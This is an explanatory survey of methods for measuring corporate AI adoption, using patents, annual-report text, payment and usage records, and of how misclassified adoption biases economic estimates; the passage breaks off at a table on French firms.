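*Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (Chen, Sun and Yuan, 2026) uses patents to measure AI adoption by Chinese listed companies. The economists count each company's AI patents by code and add them up over time, writing off 15% of the total each year. Ten patents in 2018 count as 8.5 in 2019 and 5.2 in 2022 if the company files no more. The variable measures accumulated ability to invent, and the economists often call it "AI capability", but their summary describes the results as effects of "AI adoption".

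One study finds that companies with more AI patents write clearer and more detailed job adverts. Those companies may well have better-informed recruiters, but the patents do not show that a recruiter used AI. The mismatch between patents and recruiters' use of AI would be worse in more recent data, because a company whose recruiters write every advert with a chatbot would score zero on a patent measure if it had no AI patents.

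Patents also appear with a delay, because patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after filing, and approval can take longer. Babina and colleagues allow for this by looking for patents up to two years after the year an employee held a job. Government policy can also affect the number of patents. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) links a rise in Chinese AI patents in 2019–2020 partly to subsidies and official targets that followed a 2017 national AI plan. A researcher who used patents to measure adoption would mistake some of the response to those subsidies for wider AI use.

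### Counting words in company reports

Listed US companies publish an annual report, Form 10-K, in which managers describe the business and its risks. The quickest way to estimate AI use from these reports is to count AI terms. *Forecasting financial distress* uses the natural logarithm of one plus the number of AI terms in a company's annual report as its main AI variable. The logarithm limits the influence of companies that mention AI most often. Going from no mentions to 10 raises the variable by 2.4, while going from 100 to 110 raises it by less than 0.1. The paper describes its measures as indirect proxies because reports do not directly show how far a company has integrated AI.

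Other studies reduce the count to a yes or no. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), which covers US banks, classifies a bank as an adopter of generative AI in a quarter if it uses at least one term from a list. The list includes "ChatGPT" but also "algorithmic trading" and "digital transformation", so a bank that described its new mobile app as part of a digital transformation would count. A bank whose filing gave a lawyer's qualifications could also count, because "LLM" is on the list and also stands for a law degree.

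Keyword counts have a high error rate. In a sample checked by hand for *What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026), only 49% of the keyword matches were well-supported claims about the company's own AI. A fuller classification was correct for 94% of the passages it identified as such claims. The false keyword matches were mostly unrelated acronyms in earlier reports and mostly remarks about AI elsewhere, such as at other organisations, in later ones. Because the type of error changed over time, subtracting a constant error rate from a series of keyword counts would not give a reliable trend.

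*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) shows that counting every mention of AI in company filings can overstate the growth in reported use. The study covers companies that belonged to the S&P 500 at any time from 2017 to 2025. It counts a passage as "operational" only if it names the company or one of its units, an AI technology and an application, and states that the technology is already in use. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, AI passages per 100 filings rose 6.3-fold, while operational ones rose 3.3-fold. The operational share of all AI passages fell from about 26% to 13%.

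Karasan's method is also a good example of how to use a language model without trusting it. The model labelled all 26,279 passages, and a person then checked 1,000 of them. The check supplies a correction:

corrected count = model's count + (passages it missed − passages it wrongly included), scaled up from the checked sample

Suppose a model finds 100 operational passages among 1,000. Someone checks a random 100 of the 1,000 and finds three that the model missed and one that it wrongly included. Each checked passage represents ten, so the net undercount of two becomes 20 and the corrected count is 120. This correction depends on accurate checking. In Karasan's study, an AI-assisted review later changed the labels on 68 of the first 200 passages, which suggests that many cases were hard to judge.

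### Grading companies with a language model

Yu and colleagues go further and grade the whole company. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini receives every paragraph of the 10-K that contains an AI term and applies this scale:

| Score | Meaning | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no sign of current use | Everest, an insurer, mentions AI only in connection with new regulation |
| 2 | exploring, or building capacity | Best Buy trains employees in AI |
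| 3 | in specific products or processes | Fiserv uses AI in customer service and against fraud |
| 4 | in production, with expected financial gains | FedEx expects AI to make its operations more efficient |
| 5 | central to strategy and financial performance | Meta uses AI across its apps and advertising |

In 2025, 18% of the companies scored 1, 61% scored 2 or 3, and 21% scored 4 or 5. The adoption rate is therefore 82% if exploration counts as adoption and 21% if it doesn't.

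The scores' industry averages have a correlation of 0.76 with the Census Bureau's survey and 0.87 with payment data from the company Ramp. Like Schubert's check, this shows that the measure ranks industries roughly correctly, which is much easier than ranking companies within an industry.

A deeper problem is that the top scores depend partly on financial claims. A score of 4 requires a company's report to show expected financial gains as well as widespread AI, and a score of 5 requires AI to be central to financial performance. Managers whose business is doing well may find it easier to write such passages, so part of the relation that Yu and colleagues find between high scores and higher profit margins may come from the definition of the score. A scale that graded only what the AI does and how widely the company uses it would avoid this.

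Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, apply a language model to sentences from about 340,000 earnings calls. The model agreed with human readers on 87% of 500 test sentences. They count a company as an adopter only after two consecutive quarters with evidence of AI, so that a single answer to an analyst's question is not enough.

Rice and Guerrini define AI adoption broadly, counting pilots and investment, so they count as adoption a customer-service chatbot pilot that Max Financial Services described to investors. Karasan would classify the same sentence as a pilot and exclude it from operational use. Yu and colleagues score pilot-testing as a 3, the middle of their scale. All three studies apply language models to similar kinds of text, but their methods would give different answers about whether this company had adopted AI.

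### False claims and silence

The accuracy figures compare the model's reading of a sentence with a person's, so both can be wrong if the sentence is untrue. Yu and colleagues chose 10-K reports partly because US law forbids materially false statements in them, which probably discourages false claims but does not prevent them entirely.

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, charged two investment advisers with "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, one of them, Delphia, claimed to use machine learning to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", but the SEC found that Delphia did not have this capability. Funds Society reports that the false statements appeared on Delphia's website, in a press release and in its SEC filings, and that the two firms paid $400,000 in penalties.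 Because Delphia's claim names the company, a technology and an application, and describes them as in use, even a good classifier would have accepted it as evidence of AI use.

Delphia did not publish 10-Ks, but the SEC has also acted against a listed company, Presto Automation. In January 2025 the SEC settled charges that Presto had made misleading statements about an AI product that takes orders at drive-through restaurants (Cooley PubCo, 2025). Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of misleading investors. They alleged that contract workers manually completed purchases that the company attributed to AI (Leiva, Kernisky and Magee, 2025). These cases show that some companies exaggerate their use of AI, but a handful of enforcement actions cannot show how common this is.

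Some researchers try to measure exaggeration from the text alone. *The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation* (2026) uses an index that rises with the share of a Chinese company's AI sentences that are merely descriptive. Vagueness is a poor guide to honesty, because a cautious company may describe real systems in general terms and a false claim can be fairly specific, as Delphia's was.

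Companies can also use AI without mentioning it. An oil company has little reason to tell shareholders that its accountants use a chatbot, and it may prefer not to tell competitors how it chooses where to drill. In 2025, 55% of the energy companies in Yu and colleagues' data scored 1. Some of them probably use no AI, but the reports don't show which ones.

Karasan found AI passages in only 39% of the annual reports and does not take their absence from the rest as evidence of non-use. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (2026), a study of investment advisers, gives the same caution. Researchers who need a comparison group of non-users often cannot be this careful, and they include companies that don't mention AI.

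### Which question each source can answer

Babina proposes choosing a measure based on what it captures. The table applies the three distinctions in Babina's review to the sources above, but replaces what investors believe with what a firm tells the public.

| Source | Invention or use | Built or bought | Activity or statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | invention | built | activity, often years late |
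| Work profiles | both | mostly built | activity, as employees describe it |
| Job adverts | both | mostly built, some bought since 2022 | hiring plans |
| Company reports and earnings calls | both | both | statements to investors |

Patents are a reasonable measure for studying whether inventing AI makes a firm grow. None of the four measures is good enough to show whether buying a chatbot makes an accountancy firm more productive, and company reports do not exist for most accountancy firms.

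The available data often determine what a study can examine. Of the 44 studies in Castellacci's review, 35 examine adoption and nine examine invention. Seventeen indicate whether firms built or bought their AI, but 11 of these use data that cover only one group, since patent records contain only developers and a vendor's records contain only its customers. Only six studies compare the two groups. Four record what the AI is for, and only one of those compares effects across purposes, although official American and European surveys collect this information.

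Castellacci cites research by Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli in which firms that developed their own AI remained more productive after adjustment for selection, while firms that bought it did not. If this holds more widely, studies that measure AI use through patents or specialist staff will tend to find productivity gains, while studies that measure it through purchases will tend to find little gain, even if both use the same outcome data and contain no errors.

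## Payment and usage records

A paid invoice is better evidence of adoption than a sentence in an annual report, because it shows that the firm spent money on AI on a known date. AI vendors' logs are more detailed, since they record how much each customer uses the product. But each dataset covers only the customers of the company that collected it.

The best-known payment measure is the Ramp AI Index, a monthly estimate of the share of US businesses that pay for AI. Ramp issues company cards and pays firms' bills, so it holds transaction records for more than 85,000 American businesses. According to Ramp (2026), 55.9% of them paid for AI in September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier. Ramp puts the October rate at 56.8%.

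### Matching payments to vendors

Card networks give each merchant a category code, but the codes are too coarse to identify AI vendors. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) explains that Ramp therefore keeps its own merchant database. Ramp's software also reads the individual lines on receipts and bills, so it can find an AI product on an invoice from a company that also sells other things. Bills matter because 66% of the spending in Stevens's data goes by bank transfer. A researcher with only card records would miss most of the money, probably including many of the largest AI contracts.

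Researchers also have to decide which vendors to count. Wheat, Mac and Passalacqua (2026), in *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses*, looked for payments to more than 500 AI tools by 4.6 million small firms that bank with Chase. Stevens counted only OpenAI and Anthropic, because payments to Google, Microsoft and Meta are hard to divide between AI and other products. Stevens estimates that the firms that relied most on online freelancers spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance marketplaces. This excludes any AI bought from Microsoft or Google, so replacing the freelancers may have cost more than the estimate suggests.

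### Thresholds and dates

The Ramp AI Index counts a firm as an adopter in any month in which it pays for AI, however little. Wheat and colleagues count a firm from its first payment onwards, even if it never pays again. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, link Ramp's records to employment data and use a stricter rule:

adoption month = first month t in which spending is at least $100 in t, t + 1 and t + 2

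The three rules treat the same invented firm differently:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending | $20 | $0 | $150 | $40 | $120 | $300 | $280 |
| Any payment this month | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Any payment so far | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $100 for three months | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The firm counts as an adopter from January under one rule and from May under another. A study that compared its hiring before and after May would include some months of AI use in the "before" period.

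The $100 rule sensibly excludes a firm where one employee tries a chatbot once on the company card, but it also excludes a four-person firm where everyone has a $20 subscription. In the Chase data, about three quarters of the small firms that paid for AI in 2025 spent $90 a month or less, so most of them would never count as adopters under this rule. Read literally, the rule would also exclude a firm that pays $6,000 in a single annual invoice. Counting any payment has the opposite fault, since one $20 subscription can make a company with 5,000 employees an adopter.

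A firm's first payment for AI may come long after its first use, because staff often start with a free version. A firm that moves an existing ChatGPT subscription to Ramp will seem to have adopted AI in the month it switched. Kharazian and colleagues reduce this error by leaving out firms with too few Ramp records from before their AI spending began.

### Firms that chose Ramp

Firms that choose a new finance platform such as Ramp are probably keener on new software than most, which Ramp (2025) calls "a fair criticism" of its index. The St. Louis Fed's figure for AI adoption, more than half of businesses, comes from that index, so it describes Ramp's customers rather than "all businesses", as the Fed's blog post puts it.

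Adjusting for firm size would not solve the problem. Half of Ramp's small customers (those with 1 to 24 employees, according to TechInformed) paid for AI in September 2026. The Census Bureau's survey found that only about 23% of firms with fewer than 50 employees used it at around that time. Ramp argues that surveys undercount, and the old Census question certainly did. But the Chase study, which also uses payments, found that only 26.1% of small firms with employees had ever paid for AI by December 2025. In that month alone, 46.6% of Ramp's customers paid for it, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Ramp has larger customers, and Chase has no record of payments that a firm makes through another bank. Even so, much of the gap probably comes from the kind of firm that signs up with Ramp.

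Wheat and colleagues note that their overall rate of 17.7% is in line with the Census survey. The agreement is partly coincidental, because their rate includes businesses without employees, which the Census survey leaves out, and counts any payment since 2019, while the Census question covers two weeks.

The mix of Ramp's customers also changes. The index covered about 30,000 firms in early 2025 and covers more than 85,000 now, so the adoption rate can rise because AI users join Ramp, even if no existing customer starts paying for AI. Following a fixed group of firms would separate this effect from adoption by existing customers.

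Ramp also has a commercial interest in AI adoption. It sells its platform to the firms it measures, including a product for managing their AI spending. This is not a reason to dismiss the index, and Ramp publishes declines in spending as well as increases.

### Figures that change after publication

Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (May 2026) reported that 34.4% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in April and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Ramp then changed its method to capture large contracts better. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (June 2026) put Anthropic at 41%, up 2.5 points in a month, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1 points. These changes imply that, under the new method, OpenAI was still ahead in April, with 39.6% to Anthropic's 38.5%.

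Late transactions can also reverse a result. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that monthly AI spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August. Ramp's next release put the August figure at $8,568.

### AI without its own payment

Ramp thinks its index understates AI use among its customers, because free tools and employees' personal accounts involve no company payment. It also says it probably undercounts Gemini users, because Google includes its Gemini models in some of its Workspace office subscriptions. In December 2025, Ramp counted only 4.3% of its customers as paying Google for AI.

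AI features inside accounting or sales software appear in payment records only if the vendor charges for them separately. If a vendor starts billing separately for a feature that was included in the standard price, customers who already had it will look like new adopters.

Firms can also buy models through an intermediary. Amazon's cloud service, for example, sells access to Anthropic's models, and a researcher cannot identify the AI spending if the bill shows only a total for cloud computing. Routing platforms give a firm access to many vendors' models through one account, so a payment to the platform does not show which model the firm bought. Ramp uses these payments to estimate how many firms use open-source models, but warns that the estimate is probably too high because the platforms sell other models too.

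A payment does not prove use, either. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that a company may buy a subscription its staff rarely open.

### How much AI a firm uses

Among Ramp's customers that pay for AI, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee in September 2026, and the median firm in the top 1% spent $9,568. A yes-or-no adoption variable gives both firms the same value. Kharazian and colleagues measure intensity as monthly AI spending per employee over the first three months after adoption, and they find employment growth only among the heaviest-spending third of adopters. They divide by the number of employees just before adoption, because otherwise a firm that hired after adopting AI would look like a lighter user.

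Spending is an imperfect measure of use because prices change. Vendors charge for many services by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Some firms let Ramp import their usage records from AI vendors. Between the last week of September and the fourth week of October 2026, these firms' spending on tokens rose by 8.9%, but the number of tokens they used rose by 37.1%.

These records also show which model a firm used, which payment totals do not. The most capable models accounted for 53% of tokens at their peak in August 2026 and 45% a few weeks later, as some firms made cheaper models the default. Researchers studying frontier AI need this information because two firms with equal bills may be using very different models.

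The dates in payment and usage records help to show how firms use AI. Kharazian and Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, report that token use falls sharply at weekends, as other company spending does, and conclude that people still direct most AI use. The pattern is some evidence for this, but an AI agent that handles customers' orders without supervision would also use fewer tokens when there were few orders.

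### ChatGPT Enterprise logs

The main usage-log study, *How Organizations Use AI*, covers ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that organisations buy and manage for their staff. For organisations that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2026, the data include the adoption date and weekly counts of active users, messages and output tokens (a measure of how much text the model produces). Weeks without activity count as zero, so the data show whether a firm uses the product or only pays for it.

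The researchers took job titles from customers' administrative records and used a language model to sort them by type of job and seniority. This gave them 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, which they studied six months after each organisation adopted. For 973 of these organisations, an automated classifier sorted 8.7 million messages into 60 kinds of task. To study US public companies, the researchers matched accounts to stock-market tickers, partly with a language model, and added the companies' financial data. They obtained usage records for 417 public companies, which are typically much larger than the 11,784 without a matched account.

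Total output tokens grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Firms that had adopted by June 2025 accounted for about half of that growth, as their use rose nearly fourfold. A yes-or-no adoption variable would show no change at these firms, so a study that pooled 2025 and 2026 would average the effects of very different amounts of AI use.

Use accelerated in early 2026 at firms that had adopted AI at different times. This suggests that something affected all customers at once, such as a better product, and that firms were not just gradually learning to use it. Token counts are an imperfect measure of how much staff rely on AI, because they rise when a model writes longer answers, even if nobody asks more questions.

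In the logs, early-career workers make up only 7% of active ChatGPT users at the average firm, but they send eight or nine more messages a week than the average user there. The researchers could not calculate what share of junior staff use ChatGPT, because they did not know how many people each firm employed in each role. More than half of active users used ChatGPT to write documentation or other technical text in a given week.

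Task labels need more caution than message counts. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a worker survey with task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot chats, and found that no two sources had a correlation above 0.4. A classifier usually has the chat but not the user's occupation, so it tends to assign generic labels. Over 15% of the ChatGPT chats were labelled as editing documents, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. The ChatGPT Enterprise study avoids part of this problem by using broad activities such as writing and debugging instead of tasks tied to occupations.

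### Customers of other vendors

A company with no ChatGPT Enterprise account may use Claude or Gemini, or reach OpenAI's models in another way. The researchers removed known customers of OpenAI's other products from the comparison group, but they could not identify customers of OpenAI's competitors.

Ramp's figures indicate how many adopters a single vendor's records could miss. In September 2026, 55.9% of Ramp's customers paid for AI and 40.6% paid OpenAI, so 15.3% paid only other vendors. A researcher with only OpenAI's customer list would have counted those firms as non-adopters, and they would have made up about a quarter of the 59.4% given that label.

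The researchers expect this error to shrink the measured gap if other vendors' customers resemble ChatGPT Enterprise customers. Suppose AI users average $500,000 of revenue per employee and non-users $300,000. If a quarter of the comparison group uses a rival's model, that group averages $350,000, which reduces the measured gap from $200,000 to $150,000. If the rival's customers instead had less revenue per employee than non-users, the error would widen the gap.

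The same problem affects measures of intensity. Some firms pay several vendors, and a firm that moves half its work from ChatGPT to Claude would appear in OpenAI's logs to be cutting its use of AI.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI employs three of the study's five researchers and paid the other two, who are academics, as contractors. They published token growth as a multiple of the June 2025 level, not as a number of tokens. To protect sensitive information about OpenAI's business, they also used only a random sample of the matched public companies, so readers cannot work out what share of public companies are customers. OpenAI tested the task classifier on an internal benchmark that outsiders cannot inspect.

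The Ramp employment study has a similar weakness, since two of its three economists work at Ramp and the third works at Revelio Labs, which supplied the employment data. Customers have good reason to want their bills and messages kept private, and both teams disclose the main gaps in their data. But outside economists cannot rerun either analysis with a different vendor list, threshold or comparison group.

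## What recording adoption wrongly does to an estimate

Surveys, job adverts, company reports and payment records give conflicting evidence about which firms use AI, so a researcher who relies on any one of them will put some firms in the wrong group. The resulting error in the estimate depends on how many misplaced firms each group contains and whether those firms perform differently from the rest.

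### Errors unrelated to the outcome

Suppose there is no selection bias, so users and non-users would have performed equally well without AI. Suppose also that AI helps the users that the data miss as much as the users that the data find. The average outcome of the recorded adopters is then the no-AI average plus the effect of AI multiplied by the share of them that really use it. The same holds for the recorded non-adopters, since some of them use AI too. Subtracting one average from the other leaves:

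estimated effect = true effect × (share of recorded adopters that really use AI − share of recorded non-adopters that really use AI)

If AI adds 2 points to growth, and 90% of recorded adopters and 20% of recorded non-adopters use it, the first group gains 1.8 points on average and the second 0.4. The estimate is then 1.4 points, or 70% of the true effect. Aigner (1973), in *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*, derived this shrinkage, called attenuation, for ordinary regressions. Lewbel (2007), in *Estimation of Average Treatment Effects with Misclassification*, found it in models that do not assume a linear relationship. As with selection bias, a larger sample does not reduce attenuation, because it does not change either share.

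| Case | Recorded adopters that use AI | Recorded non-adopters that use AI | Estimate as a share of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% of firms use AI, data find 10% | all | 7 of 90 | 92% |
| 60% of firms use AI, data find 30% | all | 30 of 70 | 57% |
| 1 firm in 100 adopts, 7 more switch to "yes" | 1 of 8 | none | 12.5% |

The first case resembles the Census Bureau's change of wording in November 2025. In every 100 firms, the old question missed about 7 of the 17 users, but these barely affected the comparison group's average because the group also included 83 firms that did not use AI. In the second case, the data miss half the users, only a slightly larger share, but the estimate understates the effect by 43%. Missed users bias the estimate more as AI spreads because the comparison group contains fewer true non-users.

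In the third case, a researcher follows 100 firms across the change of wording and compares growth at the firms that switched from "no" to "yes" with growth at the others. Of the eight firms that switched, only one had newly adopted AI. The other seven already used it in the office and said so for the first time because the new question covered office work. Nothing changed at those seven firms, so a true effect of 4 points would look like half a point. The researcher can avoid this by ignoring switches that coincide with the new wording.

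The same formula applies to difference-in-differences, which compares changes in outcomes, as Denteh and Kédagni (2022) prove in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*. They also show that when the only errors are false positives, as in the third case, the estimate keeps the right sign even if the errors are related to the size of the effect. Both results require that the recorded groups would have followed parallel trends without AI.

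False positives do most damage when few firms use AI. Consider a hypothetical source that always misses half the users and wrongly lists 3% of non-users:

| Firms that use AI | Recorded adopters that use it | Recorded non-adopters that use it | Estimate as a share of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 3% | 44% |
| 20% | 81% | 11% | 69% |
| 60% | 96% | 44% | 53% |
| 90% | 99% | 82% | 17% |

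An economist using this source every year would see the estimated effect of AI grow and then fall sharply, although the true effect never changed. Estimates from different years are therefore hard to compare, even when the method is the same.

### When missed users gain more or less

If the firms that the data miss gain more or less from AI than the firms that the data find, the two groups need separate effects. Denteh and Kédagni's general result is:

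estimated effect = share of recorded adopters that use AI × effect on recorded users − share of recorded non-adopters that use AI × effect on missed users

In the second case above, if the 30 missed firms gain nothing, the estimate equals the full effect on the 30 recorded ones. If the recorded firms gain 1 point and the missed ones 3, the estimate is 1 − 0.43 × 3, or about −0.3, so AI would appear to harm firms even though every user benefits. In Denteh and Kédagni's simulations, the true effect was 3 and the errors fell on the units with the largest gains. Misclassifying 20% of units cut the estimate to 0.2, and misclassifying 30% made it −0.8. In *On the Estimation of Treatment Effects with Endogenous Misreporting*, Nguimkeu, Denteh and Tchernis reach a similar conclusion about people who misreport their participation in social programmes.

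Firms whose AI use goes unrecorded probably gain less from it on average than recorded users, since a firm with a chatbot in one office is easier to overlook than one that has rebuilt its warehouse around AI. The simple formula would then overstate the bias. But some heavy users keep their AI use quiet to protect their methods.

### When successful firms are readier to say yes

Errors in recording adoption can also depend on the outcome. Suppose AI has no effect on growth. Of 1,000 firms, half grow by 6% and half do not grow, and 200 firms in each half use AI. Executives at growing firms are proud of their technology, and 180 of the 200 that use AI report it. At the stagnant firms, only 100 of the 200 do. The 280 recorded adopters grow by 3.9% on average and the other 720 firms by 2.7%. AI appears to add 1.2 percentage points of growth, even though no firm falsely reported using it.

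If AI added 1 point to each user's growth, the same reporting would produce an estimate of about 2 points. Difference-in-differences would not remove the error, because growth is already a change over time. Negi and Negi (2022) point out more generally, in *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment*, that the recorded groups can follow different trends even when true users and non-users would have moved in parallel.

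The bias can also run the other way. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) classifies about 12% of its quarterly observations on some 2,300 Chinese listed companies as "high rhetoric, low investment" in AI. If a study counted 40% of all the observations as adoption based on company text, about 30% of those counted would be in this category. Companies that talk up AI to distract investors from weak results would lower the adopters' average, while those that talk it up when results are strong would raise it.

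Language models can introduce such errors even when companies report honestly. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used one to label 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or on-site and then estimated the pay gap between them. The model identified adverts that announced remote work at the top of a short text but missed many that mentioned it once in a long one, and long adverts tended to be for better-paid jobs. It missed 55% of remote jobs, and these paid about 8% more than comparable ones it identified. The estimated pay gap was about 9%, compared with 15% after correction, and roughly two thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many. Studies that apply language models to annual reports run the same risk if profitable companies write longer reports.

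### Light and heavy users in one category

A yes-or-no variable can be accurate and still not show how much people use AI or how many business functions use it. Allen reports that in the US executive survey of November 2025, 35% of respondents used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for between one and five hours. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that used AI in a business function did so in three functions or fewer.

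Suppose 10% of adopters use AI heavily and gain 5 points of growth, while the rest gain nothing. The average effect on adopters is 0.5 points. If the share of heavy users rises to 30% the next year, the average triples to 1.5 points, although neither kind of firm gains more than before. Each estimate is correct for its year's mix of users, but would be a poor forecast for a firm that plans to use AI heavily.

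A single adoption variable can also hide differences between kinds of AI use. In the Census supplement, firms that used AI in more business functions were more likely to report cutting jobs because of it. Broader use by workers in their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts once the economists accounted for business functions and investment. These are correlations, and only 2% of firms reported any such cuts.

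Raising the threshold for adoption is only a partial solution, because it moves light users into the comparison group. If these firms benefit from AI, they shrink the estimate just as users wrongly recorded as non-users do. Keeping light users as a third group avoids this if the data accurately record how heavily firms use AI.

### Checking a sample

A researcher who knows how many firms are in the wrong group can correct the estimate. The standard way to find out is a validation sample, in which someone establishes the truth for a small number of firms. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the correction is a division:

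true effect = estimated effect ÷ (share of recorded adopters that use AI − share of recorded non-adopters that use AI)

Suppose a study finds an effect of 1.4 points, and a check finds that 190 of 200 recorded adopters (95%) and 50 of 200 recorded non-adopters (25%) use AI. The difference between the shares is 0.7, so the corrected effect is 1.4 ÷ 0.7, or 2 points. Because the check covers only 400 firms, the divisor could plausibly be between 0.63 and 0.77, which gives an effect from about 1.8 to 2.2 points before allowing for chance in the main study.

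Researchers often check only the recorded adopters because that group is smaller. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* reports 94% accuracy for its classifier from a check of this kind. The result shows that most passages the classifier accepted were sound claims, but not how many AI users the classifier recorded as non-adopters. Farahat's language model would have passed the same test, since it rarely labelled an on-site job as remote.

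The division is not enough if errors may depend on the outcome. In the invented example of proud executives, a check would find 120 users among the 720 recorded non-adopters, 20 of them growing and 100 stagnant. Moving them into the adopter group makes both groups half growing and half stagnant, and the false effect disappears. Farahat's procedure makes this kind of correction statistically, by comparing true and recorded labels in a sample from both groups and scaling up the differences. The people who read the sample must not see the outcome, because it could influence their judgement. They must also read many recorded non-adopters, because in the LinkedIn data one advert read from that group could represent 300.

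It is harder to establish which firms actually use AI. Agricultural economists can use DNA tests to check which crop varieties farmers grow. *Estimating the productivity impacts of technology adoption in the presence of misclassification* (Wossen, Abdoulaye and colleagues, 2018) compared farmers' reports with DNA tests and found 25% false negatives and 10% false positives. The errors were related to household characteristics and biased the estimated effect on productivity by about 22 percentage points. There is no equivalent test for AI use. An auditor could interview each department and inspect invoices and software logs, but this is expensive and requires the firm's consent, and the firms that consent may be unusual.

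### Two measures of the same firms

Two imperfect measures can partly replace a validation sample if their errors are independent. Suppose 400 of 1,000 firms use AI, and it adds 2 points to their growth. A survey identifies 320 of the users and invoices identify 200, and neither wrongly lists a non-user. The survey alone gives an estimate of 1.76 points, because 80 of the 680 firms it records as non-adopters use AI. Invoices alone give 1.5 points, because 200 of the 800 firms without an invoice use AI.

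The researcher can also use the invoices as an instrument for the survey answer, dividing the 1.5-point gap in growth between firms with and without invoices by the difference in their survey adoption rates. The survey finds AI at 80% of the firms with invoices and 20% of those without, a difference of 60 points, and 1.5 ÷ 0.6 gives 2.5 points. This is too high because the true difference in use is 75 points (100% against 25%), and 1.5 ÷ 0.75 would give exactly 2. The survey misses a fifth of users in both groups, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. In general:

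instrument estimate = true effect ÷ (1 − share of users the survey misses − share of non-users it wrongly lists)

The simple comparison is too low and the instrument estimate too high, so the true figure is between 1.76 and 2.5. Thomas Kane, Cecilia Rouse and Douglas Staiger suggested using the instrument estimate as an upper bound in a 1999 paper on the returns to schooling. With two noisy measurements of a continuous quantity, such as AI spending, the instrument would give the right answer if the noise were purely random. *Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor* (2019) explains that this can't happen with a yes-or-no variable, whose error is always correlated with its true value because a record can only understate a user and overstate a non-user.

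Two measures can even determine the effect exactly. They sort firms into four groups, from "yes" on both to "no" on both. The group sizes supply three independent numbers and the groups' average outcomes supply four more, which matches the seven unknowns: the true share of users, two error rates for each measure, and the average outcome with and without AI. *Identification and Estimation of Regression Models with Misclassification* (Mahajan, 2006) proves more generally that one additional variable correlated with the true status can be enough.

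Independence is a demanding condition, though, because a light user may both forget AI on the survey and have no invoice for it. Suppose the survey still finds 320 users, but these are now all 200 with invoices and only 120 of the others. The survey's adoption rates are then 100% among firms with invoices and 15% among firms without, and the instrument estimate is 1.5 ÷ 0.85, or 1.76. The two estimates are now equal and too low, so they no longer bracket the true effect. *Correcting for Misclassified Binary Regressors Using Instrumental Variables* shows that error rates often vary with the instrument in routine applications, and offers an estimator that allows for this.

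The second measure must also be related to the outcome only through AI. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) uses the share of AI specialists in an industry's 2016 workforce. This share has a correlation of 0.77 with AI use across sectors in the Annual Business Survey, and 0.57 across narrower industries in the Census Bureau's two-weekly survey. But AI use has a correlation of 0.92 with cloud computing use across sectors. Two measures may therefore agree because both identify firms with modern software, in which case the estimate would include the benefits of that software.

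### Bounds

Without a validation sample or a good second measure of adoption, a researcher can still put bounds on the true effect. If recording errors are unrelated to the outcome, and the share of recorded adopters in the wrong group plus the share of recorded non-adopters in the wrong group is at most λ, the true effect lies between the estimate and the estimate divided by 1 − λ. For example, if at most 10% of recorded adopters and 30% of recorded non-adopters are in the wrong group, λ is 0.4, and an estimate of 1 point implies a true effect between 1 and 1.67 points.

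In the Census supplement for the winter of 2025–26, 18% of US firms reported using AI in a business function, and between 23% and 41% used it either there or through their workers. If every "yes" was true, then out of every 100 firms, 82 were recorded as non-adopters, and between 5 and 23 of those used AI. A study based on the business-function question would then find roughly 72% to 94% of the true effect.

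The executive survey's employment-weighted adoption rate of 78%, against 32% in the Census supplement, implies a much larger loss. If the executives were right, an employment-weighted study using the Census answers would recover only about a third of the effect. The true share is probably higher, because many of the additional adopters are likely to be light users with less to gain.

These bounds do not address selection. Frazis and Loewenstein's *Estimating Linear Regressions with Mismeasured, Possibly Endogenous, Binary Explanatory Variables* shows how to combine limits on misreporting with an instrument when firms' own circumstances influence adoption. Denteh and Kédagni use several data sources with different error rates to derive bounds for errors that may depend on the outcome. Their method requires the sources to cover the same population, so researchers could not use it to combine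 Ramp's customers with the Census Bureau's sample without first restricting both to comparable firms.

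## Which firms adopt, and how that distorts comparisons

Selection bias would remain even if records were accurate. Its size would depend on how adopters differed from other firms before they adopted and how much of that difference researchers can observe.

### How adopters differ from other firms

*Artificial intelligence, complementary assets and productivity* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2023) links French company accounts to an official survey of about 9,000 firms on whether they used AI in 2018. Among firms with at least ten employees, 9.9% bought AI from outside suppliers and 3.2% developed their own. In total, 11.4% used AI, so about 1.7% did both.

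| French firms, 2018 | Non-users | Buyers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees (average) | 51 | 137 | 268 |
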